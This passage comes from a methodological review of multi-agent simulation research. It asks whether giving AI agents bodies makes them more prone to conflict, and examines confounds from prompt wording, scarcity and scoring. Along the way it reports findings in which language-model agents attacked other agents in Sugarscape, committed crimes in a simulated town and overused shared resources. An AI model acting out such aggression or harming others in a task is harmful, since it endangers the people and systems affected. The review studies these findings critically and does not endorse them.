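where p is the agent's tendency to follow its model's prediction. If q is 0.8, an agent with p = 1 tries 80% of the time. An agent with p = 0 does the opposite of what the prediction suggests and tries only 20% of the time.

| Level | Different models | Learning | Groups | Source of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | Calculated |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Calculated |
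| 3 | Yes | No | No | 20 runs per value of C |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | 20 runs per value of C |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20 runs per value of C |

Each run lasted 500 rounds. Learning changes an agent's p. At level 5, additional code groups agents with similar values of p, and an agent leaves its group if its loyalty falls too low. Johnson calls these groups tribes, but they don't attack each other, and the language models receive no information about them.

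Overload is the share of rounds in which too many agents try to use the resource. When capacity (C) was below about half the number of agents, level 1 had the least overload and level 2 the most. With more capacity, levels 4 and 5 had the least, almost none. Johnson concludes that more sophisticated agents make things worse when resources are scarce and better when they are plentiful.

The best-controlled comparison is between levels 4 and 5, which used the same random seeds and differed only in whether agents formed groups. In a larger test with 15 agents, forming groups reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points when C was 6 and increased it by 8.9 points when C was 10. This supports the causal claim that the effect of this grouping rule depends on scarcity. Johnson tested groups only among agents that had both diverse models and learning, so the comparison does not show what groups would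 do among agents that lack either.

The comparison with level 1 is much weaker. Johnson models these agents as independent coin tosses, each with a probability of C/7 of trying. They are therefore already adjusted to the capacity of the resource. When C is 1, they would overload it in about 26% of rounds:

1 − (6/7)⁷ − 7 × (1/7) × (6/7)⁶ ≈ 0.26

The corresponding figure at level 5 was 91.5%. But seven agents tossing fair coins, which are just as simple as level 1 agents but not adjusted to capacity, would overload the resource in about 94% of rounds. Level 1's advantage could therefore come from its adjustment to capacity rather than its lack of sophistication. This also weakens Johnson's advice that a city with seven electric cars and two charging points should use identical cheap software, because the software would need the number of cars and charging points.

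Johnson explains the effect of groups by the variance of demand. If everyone in a group acts together, this variance grows with the sum of the squared group sizes. That sum is 7² = 49 when all seven agents act as one and 3² + 3² + 1² = 19 for the usual split into groups of three, three and one, so demand varies less when the groups are smaller.

However, smaller swings in demand can make overloads more likely. Suppose that capacity C is 2 and each group tosses a fair coin to decide whether to use the resource. A single group of seven overloads it half the time. With groups of three, three and one, an overload occurs whenever at least one of the larger groups takes part, which happens 75% of the time. This is possible because average demand is 3.5 in both cases, already above capacity. The explanation therefore needs an assumption about average demand as well as variance, but the measured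 difference between levels 4 and 5 does not depend on that assumption.

Some agents did well even though the group did badly. With C at 1, level 5 agents that followed their model's predictions won 84.2% of the time. They won mostly by staying out, which scores during an overload, rather than by capturing the resource. They had learned to expect overloads. No agent in the game can harm a chosen rival or take anything from it, although Johnson compares the result to *Lord of the Flies*. The experiment is evidence about failed coordination under scarcity, which counts as conflict only under a very broad definition.

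### Comparing the measures

The table compares results at low and high supply. The sizes of the numbers are not comparable across rows, because each study counts something different.

| Study | Measure | Low supply | High supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masumori and Ikegami | Two-agent trials with an attack | 0% to 83.3%, depending on the model | No matching test |
| Mohammadi and Yavari | Uses of the forbidden grid per run, Qwen-2.5-72B | 31.3 | 19.7 |
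| Moroni and colleagues | Decisions to attack | 4–5% | 2–3% |
| *TerraLingua* | Aggression tags per agent, long memory | Below 0.093 | 0.093 |
| Hansen and colleagues | Collisions per run, individual goal | 17.2 | 12.8 |
| Johnson | Rounds with an overload, level 5 | 91.5% when C is 1 | Near zero |

Four of the five studies that compared levels of supply found more harm or congestion when supply was low. But collisions and overloads become more likely when there are fewer places to go, even if the agents behave as before. Only Moroni and colleagues and *TerraLingua* measure hostility between agents at both low and high supply, and they found opposite effects. The two studies differ in the language model, the instructions, the length of memory and whether an attack kills, any of which could explain the opposite results.

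Both Sugarscape studies tested GPT-4o-mini. In the two-agent test, it never attacked, although it was starving next to its only possible victim. In the study by Moroni and colleagues, it chose to attack in about 5–6% of decisions when one other agent was adjacent, even though attacking was riskier there because the attacker could die. If the two-agent test had six trials of about ten steps each, it contained around 120 decisions, and a 5% rate would have produced about six attacks. Hunger alone therefore doesn't explain why the model attacked in one study and not the other. One possible reason is the statement about aggression in its instructions. A researcher could test this by deleting the statement and repeating the runs.

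## Studies that vary the body, and comparisons between suites

A literature search found no study that tested the same agents with and without bodies while keeping their payoffs and information the same, although one may exist. The closest match is a prisoner's dilemma that researchers ran both as a bare payoff table and as a game on a grid. Two other experiments compared embodied agents with disembodied ones, but measured how people reacted.

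### The prisoner's dilemma with and without a map

In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023) tested Shaper, a method that trains an agent to influence what its opponent learns. The opponent was a "naive learner", which learns from its own rewards and ignores that the other player is learning too. For comparison, they trained pairs of naive learners together.

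They used three games that bear on embodiment:

- In the payoff-table version, players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each loses 1 point if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. A lone defector loses nothing and the other player loses 3.
- In the Coin Game, players move around a small grid and earn 1 point for any coin. Taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that player 2 points.
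- The third game puts the prisoner's dilemma on an 8-by-8 grid, much like Melting Pot's "in the Matrix" games. *JaxMARL* (2023), a library of multi-agent environments, includes this grid under the name STORM.

The table shows the average rewards of the two players.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper and a naive learner |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff table, per round | −2.0 and −2.0 | −0.1 and −2.8 |
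| Coin Game, per episode | 0.47 and 0.26 | 4.63 and −3.35 |
| STORM, per episode | 5.56 and 5.56 | 22.44 and 21.49 |

Naive learners always defected in the payoff-table version, and about 90% of the coins they collected in STORM were "defect" coins. So these learners didn't need bodies to defect, and having a position on a map didn't prevent it.

Shaper's results differ more. It exploited its opponent in the payoff-table version and in the Coin Game, but both players did well in STORM. The Coin Game and STORM both give agents a position, so position alone can't explain why Shaper exploited its opponent in one but not the other.

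Khan and colleagues' account of STORM suggests a more specific explanation. Early on, Shaper picked up almost all the coins, especially the "defect" ones, so its opponent had mostly "cooperate" coins left and learned to use them. Shaper could do this because the coins were scarce and it could reach them first. In the payoff-table version, a player can't use up the other's option to defect.

The payoff-table version and STORM also differ in ways that have little to do with bodies. The naive learner was a lookup table in the payoff-table version and a neural network with memory in STORM. Players in the payoff-table version always know each other's last move, while those in STORM see each other's coins only after an exchange.

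The payoffs also differ, though less obviously. Adding 3 points to every payoff in the table would not change the players' incentives, because the number of rounds is fixed. But in STORM, players influence how often they interact. They would do best to avoid each other if every exchange lost them points, but they have a reason to interact quickly if exchanges earn points. According to Khan and colleagues, naive learners in STORM raised their rewards by interacting more often.

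A better control would use the same neural network and payoffs without a map, and copy the timing of exchanges from recorded STORM games. It would also have to limit how many "defect" choices are available, as the coins do. The earlier paper *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) also used both a payoff-table prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, but the two differ in payoffs as well as setting.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) changes a single part of the body in STORM, hiding the partner's position to rule out strategies that react to the partner. In this version, both players earn 1 point if they play the same colour and nothing otherwise, so neither can gain at the other's expense. Hiding the partner in the prisoner's dilemma version would show whether being able to watch a rival affects how often agents defect.

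With language models, the wording of the instructions would have to match too. In *Hypothetical Minds* (2024), the instructions for a spatial prisoner's dilemma describe the beam as starting a "duel". A version without a map would have no beam to describe, and a model might defect less just because its instructions didn't mention a duel.

### When moving is the hard part

*Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Yasir, Howes and colleagues, 2024) changes the spatial setting while keeping the payoffs the same. The game is a stag hunt on a 5-by-5 grid. Two players earn 25 points each if they reach the stag together, and a player who reaches it alone loses 1 point. Either player can instead pick a plant for 2 points. Both see the whole grid.

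The agents trained in eight versions of a stag hunt. The versions differed in whether the players started in fixed or random places, whether the stag did, and whether the stag moved towards the nearest player or at random. In three of the four versions with a randomly moving stag, the agents almost always settled for plants, earning about 4 points between them, compared with 50 for a successful hunt. In the other five versions, they often hunted together.

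Yasir and colleagues describe foraging as the less risky choice, but if a partner hunts with probability p, hunting earns an average of 25p − (1 − p). This is more than 2 whenever p is above about 12%, so a learner with only the payoff table, facing a partner that chose at random, would have good reason to hunt. This is only a prediction, because Yasir and colleagues did not train agents on the bare table.

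Distrust probably doesn't explain the failures, because a single program that controlled both players and maximised their combined reward also did poorly in the same three versions. After practising with no reward for plants, the agents did better, hunting together often enough to average between 8 and 15 points each. The main difficulty was probably learning to catch an unpredictable stag at the same moment. A researcher who compared one of these grids with the bare table might mistake this failure to learn for evidence that bodies make agents less willing to cooperate.

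Poor control of movement can also make agents look peaceful. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (Mao and Perrault, 2026) tested a small language model, Qwen3-4B, in Clean Up. Each agent received a text description of its position, the direction it was facing and the location of the nearest dirt. In 5,250 decisions, the agents fired the cleaning beam 95.8% of the time and otherwise did nothing. They never turned towards the dirt, and they never fired at another player, because they could barely play the game.

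Mao and Perrault then let agents choose from a menu of actions, such as cleaning a particular patch of dirt, while ordinary software worked out the individual steps. After training, agents with this menu played competently. The agents all shared one reward, so the experiment doesn't test rivalry. But the menu would be a useful control in a study of conflict, because it gives agents a position without requiring them to be good at steering.

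### Experiments that measured people's reactions

In *The Dark Side of Embodiment*, Correia, Gomes and colleagues (2020) asked people to play a game in which they and two artificial teammates were a band recording albums. Four times, each player chose to improve either their instrument skills, which helped the band succeed, or their marketing skills, which raised their own profit. If the band failed, everyone lost their profits. One artificial teammate always chose instrument skills, and the other always chose marketing.

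Seventy participants played with two physical robots in the room, and another 41 played online with disembodied agents whose words appeared in speech bubbles. The table gives the main results, with ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Robots | Disembodied agents |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' cooperative choices, out of 4 | 2.40 | 2.44 |
| Identification with the team | 3.87 | 2.93 |
| Competence of the prosocial agent | 4.79 | 6.28 |
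| Competence of the selfish agent | 3.89 | 3.38 |
| Would choose the prosocial agent again | 78.6% | 97.6% |

People cooperated about equally often in both groups, but those who played with robots identified more with their team and distinguished less between the selfish and the prosocial teammate. Fifteen of the 70 people who played with robots would have chosen the selfish teammate for a future game, compared with one of the 41 online participants. Correia and colleagues worry that a robot's likeable body could distract people from its selfish behaviour.

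The two groups differed in more than whether their agents had bodies. Correia and colleagues recruited one group at an energy company and the other through an online marketplace, where they excluded 48 of 89 participants for failing attention checks. They argue that earlier research found similar results in laboratory and online samples. In a review that the conference published with *The Dark Side of Embodiment*, a peer reviewer called the confounds "striking" and asked why nobody had tested the disembodied agents in the laboratory.

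The researchers wrote the agents' strategies in advance, so the selfish robot was exactly as selfish as its disembodied counterpart. Even with better matching, the study would therefore not test whether embodied agents fight more.

In *Pitfalls of Embodiment in Human-Agent Experiment Design*, Hale, Schweitzer and Gratch (2024) asked 150 psychology students to negotiate with GPT-4, which could respond freely, over a refund for a basketball jersey. Some students saw an animated man who spoke GPT-4's words, while others saw only text. The researchers also told the model to be either professional or hostile, and tested all four combinations.

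Embodiment had no significant effect on the points students earned, but its effect on their satisfaction depended on gender. On a seven-point scale, women's average satisfaction was 0.43 lower with the embodied agent than with the text-only one (4.69 versus 5.12), while men's was 0.44 higher (5.33 versus 4.89). An average over equal numbers of men and women would have shown almost no effect. Because the animated character was always a man, the experiment can't separate the effect of having a body from the effect of having a male body.

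This study comes closer to comparing the same agent with and without a body, but the body existed only for the student. Hale and colleagues used the same GPT-4 system in both conditions, and the system did not need to protect the body, move it or see through it. The body could affect GPT-4's behaviour only by changing what the student typed. Students did write slightly less positive messages to the embodied agent.

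The results for GPT-4's own messages are unclear. Hale and colleagues report that embodiment did not significantly affect how positive these messages were (p > 0.10). But their test statistic (F = 6.66) would correspond to a p-value of about 0.01, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

### Overuse in GovSim and Commons Harvest

Without a matched experiment, it is tempting to compare two existing suites. GovSim agents have no bodies, Commons Harvest agents do, and both can ruin a shared resource by taking too much. If overuse were more common in Commons Harvest, one could subtract the GovSim rate and call the difference the effect of embodiment. But the two differ in many other ways:

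| Difference | GovSim | Commons Harvest in Melting Pot | Part of a body? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and movement | None | Agents walk to the apples | Yes |
| Sight | Everyone learns the size of the stock and all catches | Agents see only part of the map | Yes |
| Ability to strike | None | A beam removes other players | Yes, but also a permitted action |
| Type of agent | Language models | Usually neural networks that learn from reward | No |
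| Training | No practice at this game | Many practice episodes | No |
| Communication | Monthly discussion | None | No |
| Payoffs | The whole stock doubles, up to a limit | Apples grow back only near other apples | No |
| Horizon | At most 12 catches per agent | Many small decisions, one apple at a time | No |
| Measure | Months before collapse | Average reward | No |

The last row is already a problem because it pairs a reward with a number of months, and one can't be subtracted from the other. Reward is also a poor substitute for a measure of overuse. When Mao and Perrault trained language models in Commons Harvest, many more apple patches survived, but the reward hardly changed.

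Suppose a researcher solved this problem by counting how often each resource collapsed. In GovSim's original results, GPT-4o agents exhausted the resource in 46.7% of runs. Suppose agents in Commons Harvest stripped the orchard in 80% of episodes, a figure invented for this example. The difference would be about 33 percentage points.

Changing only the language model in GovSim can shift the collapse rate by more than the 33-point gap between GovSim and Commons Harvest. The collapse rate was 93.3% with GPT-4, about 47 points higher than with GPT-4o, and neither model had a body. If the change in the type of agent between GovSim and Commons Harvest also added 47 points, everything else together would have lowered the collapse rate by about 13 points. The gap is therefore compatible with bodies increasing overuse, reducing it or having no effect.

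Other differences could increase or reduce overuse. Removing discussion increased it in GovSim, so the lack of communication in Commons Harvest may increase it there too. The beam could reduce overuse, as it did in the 2017 appropriation study. Because overuse in that study rose and then fell during training, a researcher could also get a different "effect of embodiment" by stopping training earlier.

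Using language models in both suites would remove only some of these differences. Mosquera and colleagues put language models into Commons Harvest, but in groups of three instead of five, and the models could immobilise each other and had no action for talking.

A researcher could instead build a version of Commons Harvest without a map. The same language models would name a tree to pick from or an agent to immobilise, and they would all know how many apples were left. Apples would regrow by the usual rule. The researcher could then add positions, while still telling everyone how many apples were left and letting agents immobilise each other from anywhere. The software would handle the walking so that poor steering did not affect the result. Later versions could limit sight and attack range, one at a time, to show what each limit adds.

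## How prompts, roles and scoring change the result

In a version of Commons Harvest built for language models, giving an agent a position means adding sentences to its prompt about where it is, which trees it can reach and who is nearby. If the agent can starve or get hurt, the prompt also has to include text about hunger and injury. All this text can affect the model's choices, and a phrase such as "low health" may lead the model to draw on stories in which desperate people fight. If the agents then attack more often, the cause could be the body or the words that describe it.

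One sentence in a prompt can greatly change a language model's behavior. GPT-4o mostly stopped attacking after Masumori and Ikegami told it that it was playing a simulation game. Reinforcement learners have less of this problem, because a new neural network has no associations with the word "starve".

Some of the text in a prompt is part of giving an agent a body. An agent can't use its position unless it knows where it is, so this information is a mediator between embodiment and conflict. But a designer can give the position as a sentence or as coordinates, and can call the same event a hit, a tag or a punch. If these choices differ between the versions with and without bodies, they are confounders.

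A factorial design could separate the description of a body from the rules that enforce it:

| | Code ignores the body | Code enforces the body |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt does not mention a body | Plain game | Some actions fail, with a neutral message |
| Prompt describes a body | Body in words only | Full body |

A Concordia simulation that describes agents as hungry but has no rule for starvation belongs in the lower left cell. If these agents fought as much as agents with a full body, the description alone would be enough to explain the fighting.

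### One persona in three formats

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of wording in a game whose players have no bodies. Two copies of a language model play a prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing.

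The researchers gave the agents a persona that was strategic and wanted to maximise its payoff. They wrote it as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, and ran each version 30 times. GPT-5.2's cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower with the list than with the paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

They also varied the prompt, framing the game in standard terms, moral terms such as "exploit", or the language of risk. They presented the history of play as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics. The moral framing tended to increase cooperation, while the format of the history had small effects.

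*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, corrects for the number of comparisons. The table gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points. Asterisks mark differences that were not statistically significant.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
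|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona format | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0* | 8.8 |
| Format of the history | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |

DeepSeek's figure for persona format is higher than in the first paper, perhaps because the follow-up uses the largest gap between any two of the three formats. GPT-5.2's cooperation fell from 98.2% when the persona was written as a paragraph to 23.0% when it was written as a list. This matters for studies of embodiment because designers often present a body as a list of location, health and possessions. If the bodiless agents read a paragraph instead, the format alone could make the embodied agents cooperate much less.

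A scoring rule could also explain some of the gap. If a reply contained no valid move after one retry, the software counted it as defection, so a format that produced more invalid replies would look less cooperative. The software logged these failures, so researchers can compare how often they occurred in each format.

The follow-up also shows that interaction can magnify an effect of wording. Against four fixed strategies, such as always defecting or copying the opponent's last move, the change from paragraph to list shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27.1 points. When two copies of the model played each other, the shift was 75.2 points. Interaction magnified the effect for Claude and Gemini too, but reduced it slightly for DeepSeek. Testing a prompt on one agent at a time could therefore miss much of its effect on a group.

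In a second simulation, 100 agents discussed AI regulation on a social network. When Ye and colleagues rewrote the personas from bullet points to prose, GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action 99.7% of the time but the same target only 55.1% of the time. A similar change in a conflict simulation could alter who gets attacked while leaving the total number of attacks almost the same.

The two papers differ on which other settings matter in this network. For GPT-5.2, the first found that showing agents more posts strengthened echo chambers, while changing how often they became active had no significant effect. The follow-up found the reverse. So one robustness check may not settle whether a setting matters, even for the same model.

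### Matching the evidence to the claim

Ye and colleagues propose an audit scheme called TRAILS, which sorts design choices into three levels. The agent level covers the language model, persona and memory. The interaction level covers who acts when and what they can do, and the system level covers the network or map and the population. It separately lists changes in presentation, such as a new format, label or order of instructions.

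The evidence a study needs depends on its claim. An exploratory probe for patterns worth studying needs only modest checks. A claim about a mechanism, such as "embodiment causes conflict", needs stronger checks on the agents, their memory, the rules of interaction, the environment and the measurements. A claim meant to guide policy needs the strongest checks.

The scheme also distinguishes conditions relevant to the claim from implementation details. If bodies increase fighting only when food is scarce, the claim still holds in a narrower form. If they do so only when the prompt uses bullet points, the result is "implementation-sensitive" and doesn't support a general claim about bodies. Ye and colleagues exclude embodied and game agents because they study simulations of human groups, but the distinction applies equally well to artificial agents.

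Ye and colleagues agree that all empirical methods are sensitive to researchers' choices, but point out that other fields have standard ways to test for this. Few laboratories can afford to test every choice with several models, so Ye and colleagues suggest starting with the choices most likely to confound the claim. For embodiment, these include the words that describe the body.

### Six principles for simulated societies

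*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reviews 576 simulations from 350 papers that use language models to study social behaviour. PIMMUR is an acronym for six requirements. The table gives the share of simulations that violated each one, among those with enough information to judge.

| Principle | Requirement | Violated by |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, values or personality | 14.6% |
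| Interaction | Agents respond to what others do, not to statistics from the researcher | 7.4% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update an internal state over time | 16.5% |
| Minimal control | Instructions do not push agents towards the expected behaviour | 53.3% |
| Unawareness | Agents do not know what the experiment is testing | 62.3% |
| Realism | Claims about people rest on human data, not only on a theoretical model | 63.9% |

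Of the 576 simulations, 91.1% violated at least one principle and only 14 met all six. The figure for minimal control is less certain than the others because it depends on ratings by six language models. On a sample of 33 simulations, these ratings agreed only moderately with those of human reviewers, and the models often misclassified ordinary personality traits as steering.

To test unawareness, the PIMMUR researchers showed the original instructions to the same six models and asked what the experiment was about. The models answered correctly 65.2% of the time. A simulation failed the test if at least three models recognised the experiment. The failure rate was 89.5% for simulations of public goods and shared resources, 12.5% for open-ended societies and zero for crowd movement. The last two groups had only ten simulations each.

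Whether a model recognises the game may be another confounder for embodiment. A prisoner's dilemma is easy to recognise in a payoff table, but may not be on a map. If agents defected more on the map, the cause might not be embodiment but a failure to recognise a puzzle whose cooperative answer was in their training data. Researchers could check this by asking the model what each version is testing.

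The PIMMUR researchers also changed five published experiments to follow the principles:

- In a simulation of fake news, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias. Without that instruction, the share who believed the news fell from 56.1% to 32.8%.
- In a test of whether agents side with their friends' friends, balanced sets of relationships fell from 60.7% to 34.4% when agents had to infer relationships from conversation.
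- In a game of telephone, messages changed faster once the researchers removed an instruction to pass them on accurately.
- Agents followed the majority less when they heard opinions in a discussion instead of reading a count of votes.
- In a growing social network, a few agents still collected many more friends than the rest after the redesign.

The researchers conclude that reported group behaviour often vanishes or reverses under their principles. That is a strong reading of these five results, since about a third of agents still believed the fake news and the network result held. The team also chose experiments that broke either minimal control or unawareness, so these five cannot show how often published findings would fail.

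The fake-news experiment is a good example of how to test an instruction. The researchers removed one sentence, and removing it still made a difference of 16.1 percentage points after they reworded the prompts. The relationship experiment changed several things together, so they followed it with an ablation. Adding interaction alone had almost no effect. Varied profiles lowered the share of balanced relationships by 14 points, and hiding the purpose lowered it by 26.

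*The PIMMUR Principles* exempts studies of machine societies that make no claim about people, so a study of conflict between artificial agents doesn't need human data to support it. But steering the agents toward conflict would still confound a claim that their bodies caused it. This could happen in Emergence World, where one agent's role recommends physical confrontations.

### Whether the agents have anything at stake

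In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) question whether a language model can have the kind of interests that make cooperation difficult. A model learns to predict text about people with something to gain or lose, but its training does not involve living with the results of those people's choices. Downes and colleagues think this difference explains why simulated groups often cooperate more than people do.

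A common alternative explanation is that training models to be helpful makes them too cooperative. Downes and colleagues cite a study as evidence against this, in which Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, tended to cooperate more before that training than after it. This evidence covers one pair of models and one game.

One paper argues that a payoff in a prompt becomes a stake only if it carries over and limits what an agent can do later. To test whether this changes behaviour, the researchers ran 540 agents in groups of four, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro. In each of eight periods, each agent chose how much material to take from a shared store, up to 36 units. In one version, the materials did not carry over between periods. In another, each agent started with a reserve of 50 units, used 20 per period and left the game permanently if the reserve reached zero.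 A third version did not explain what happened to the materials.

The reserve gives agents a need for upkeep, which some definitions count as part of having a body. An agent had to average about 13.75 units per period to last all eight periods:

(8 × 20 − 50) / 8 = 13.75

After the game, the surviving agents stated how much they would take in response to each amount the others might take. When others took little, Llama agents with a reserve planned to take 12.1 units less than those without one. The reduction was 8.8 units for Nova agents, and Claude agents showed no clear difference. In Llama and Nova agents, the need for upkeep was associated with planning to take less, closer to the amount they needed to survive.

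However, the store turned out not to create a social dilemma. Agents always received what they asked for, the store never collapsed, and no agent's choice affected another's survival. Depending on the model, 22% to 32% of the agents with a reserve still ran out, though taking more would have saved them without harming anyone. Downes and colleagues suggest that the agents responded to the dilemma in the description instead of the actual payoffs. But an agent that believed the description had a reason to hold back, so its restraint doesn't show that it lacked interests.

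The version with a reserve also added arithmetic, a running balance, feedback, the threat of removal and text explaining them. Downes and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which of these changed the agents' plans. They propose a control with the same numbers and feedback but no removal when the balance reaches zero. A study of hunger would need the same control to separate the threat of starvation from the effect of reading about a falling number.

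No agent in the pilot planned to take the maximum regardless of what others did, whereas about 30% of people in a different game were free riders. Downes and colleagues attribute this to the agents' lack of interests, but it could also be because the agents all had the same prompt, since copies of one model may give similar answers unless they have different backgrounds. Another possible explanation is that the environment gave them nothing to free-ride on. Critics might also object that people behave selfishly in laboratory games even for trivial sums. Downes and colleagues reply that people bring interests into these games from the rest of their lives.

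The attacks by GPT-4o and the crimes in the Gemini town show that language models are not always cooperative. Downes and colleagues could answer that these models, too, were following the situation described in their prompts, which offered energy for killing or assigned a role that encouraged confrontation. If so, the prompts' wording would again explain the conflict better than embodiment does.

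An agent can face consequences that persist during a run without learning from them. Emergence World's residents can die, for example, but their models don't learn from dying. Agents in Neural MMO do learn from rewards for staying alive, so in this sense they come closer to having a stake. Downes and colleagues predict that only agents trained in this way will develop a human-like mix of cooperators and free riders, but have not yet tested this.

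### Predicting an effect and reproducing it

A language model may correctly predict how people would react to a change and still fail to act that way in a simulation. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Cascade*, tested this with 30 tasks based on classic studies of human behaviour. They first asked eight models to predict whether a change, such as a new penalty, would raise or lower a group outcome. They then had agents act out each experiment with and without the change.

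The score is the share of results in the same direction as the human study minus the share in the opposite direction. The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.847 for its predictions. In the simulations, 66.0% of its results matched the human study's direction and 20.7% went in the opposite direction, for a score of 0.453. The table shows scores by field across all eight models.

| Field | Experiments | Prediction | Simulation |
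|---|---|---|---|
| Markets, reputation and labour | 3 | 0.992 | 0.533 |
| Social psychology and group processes | 6 | 0.521 | 0.508 |
| Behavioural economics | 7 | 0.839 | 0.300 |
| Political economy | 4 | 0.750 | 0.244 |
| Culture and norms | 3 | 0.717 | 0.150 |
| Networks and communication | 7 | 0.596 | 0.011 |

Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap to errors that build up in stages. An agent may share a person's beliefs but act on them differently, and its action then changes what the other agents do. Simulations did worse when the effect had to pass through more stages, which is consistent with this explanation, but only in cases where the model had predicted the right direction. With 30 tasks, those with more stages may also have been harder for other reasons.

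Embodiment can lead to conflict through many stages. For example, hunger may lead to a theft, the theft to retaliation, and the retaliation to a lasting feud. Asking a model whether hungry agents would fight is therefore a poor substitute for running the simulation. If the simulated agents don't behave like people, that limits what the simulation can show about people, but it does not rule out a real effect among artificial agents.

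GLM-5.3's simulation score also varied with wording, from 0.220 to 0.593 across five paraphrases of the shared role instruction. Using up to twice as many agents made no significant difference, nor did changing the random seed that selected the participants. But the researchers kept the environment's seed fixed, so they did not test whether chance events in a world matter.

The scoring counts almost any difference from zero as a match or a reversal, however small, so chance could produce either even if a change had no real effect in a simulation. Because the score measures only direction, a study of conflict would also need to report how much attack rates changed and how uncertain the estimate was.

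### Checks for a claim about embodiment

A researcher who claims that bodies increase conflict should first write several versions of both the embodied and the bodiless prompt, matching format, tone and length where possible. In an invented example, five wordings of the bodiless prompt give attack rates from 6% to 24%, with an average of 14%, and five wordings of the embodied prompt give rates from 10% to 30%, with an average of 20%. If the researcher tested only one wording of each, the body could seem to lower the attack rate by as much as 14 percentage points or raise it by as much as 24. The researcher should report this range along with the average difference of 6 points.

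The same comparison should include several language models, with a separate result for each. An average over GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 would have hidden how differently they responded to the persona's format. If the body increases attacks in only one model, the claim should cover only that model.

Each version also needs repeated runs with different seeds, and each run counts as one observation, as in the simulated towns. Testing the four combinations of description and enforcement on three models, with 30 runs per combination on each model, would take 360 runs. Splitting each set of 30 evenly among five wordings would test the wording without adding runs, but six runs per wording would give only a rough estimate for each one.

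The researcher should also choose the measure of conflict before seeing the results. That measure should include a hostile act that agents can perform with or without a body, such as locking a rival out of a resource. Attacks per opportunity would be a better measure than total attacks, and invalid replies should have their own category. If a language model decides whether an attack succeeds, as a game master may in Concordia, the researcher should count attempts separately from successes. Having people check a sample of any events that a language model labels as hostile would also help.

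These demands would be excessive for many simulations in this field, whose designers wanted to explore what agents might do. Ye and colleagues accept that exploratory work needs less evidence, but still want some sign that a pattern doesn't depend on a single prompt, seed or model. One run can show that agents can steal under particular instructions. To claim that they stole because they were hungry, a researcher would also need runs without hunger, with the prompt worded in more than one way.
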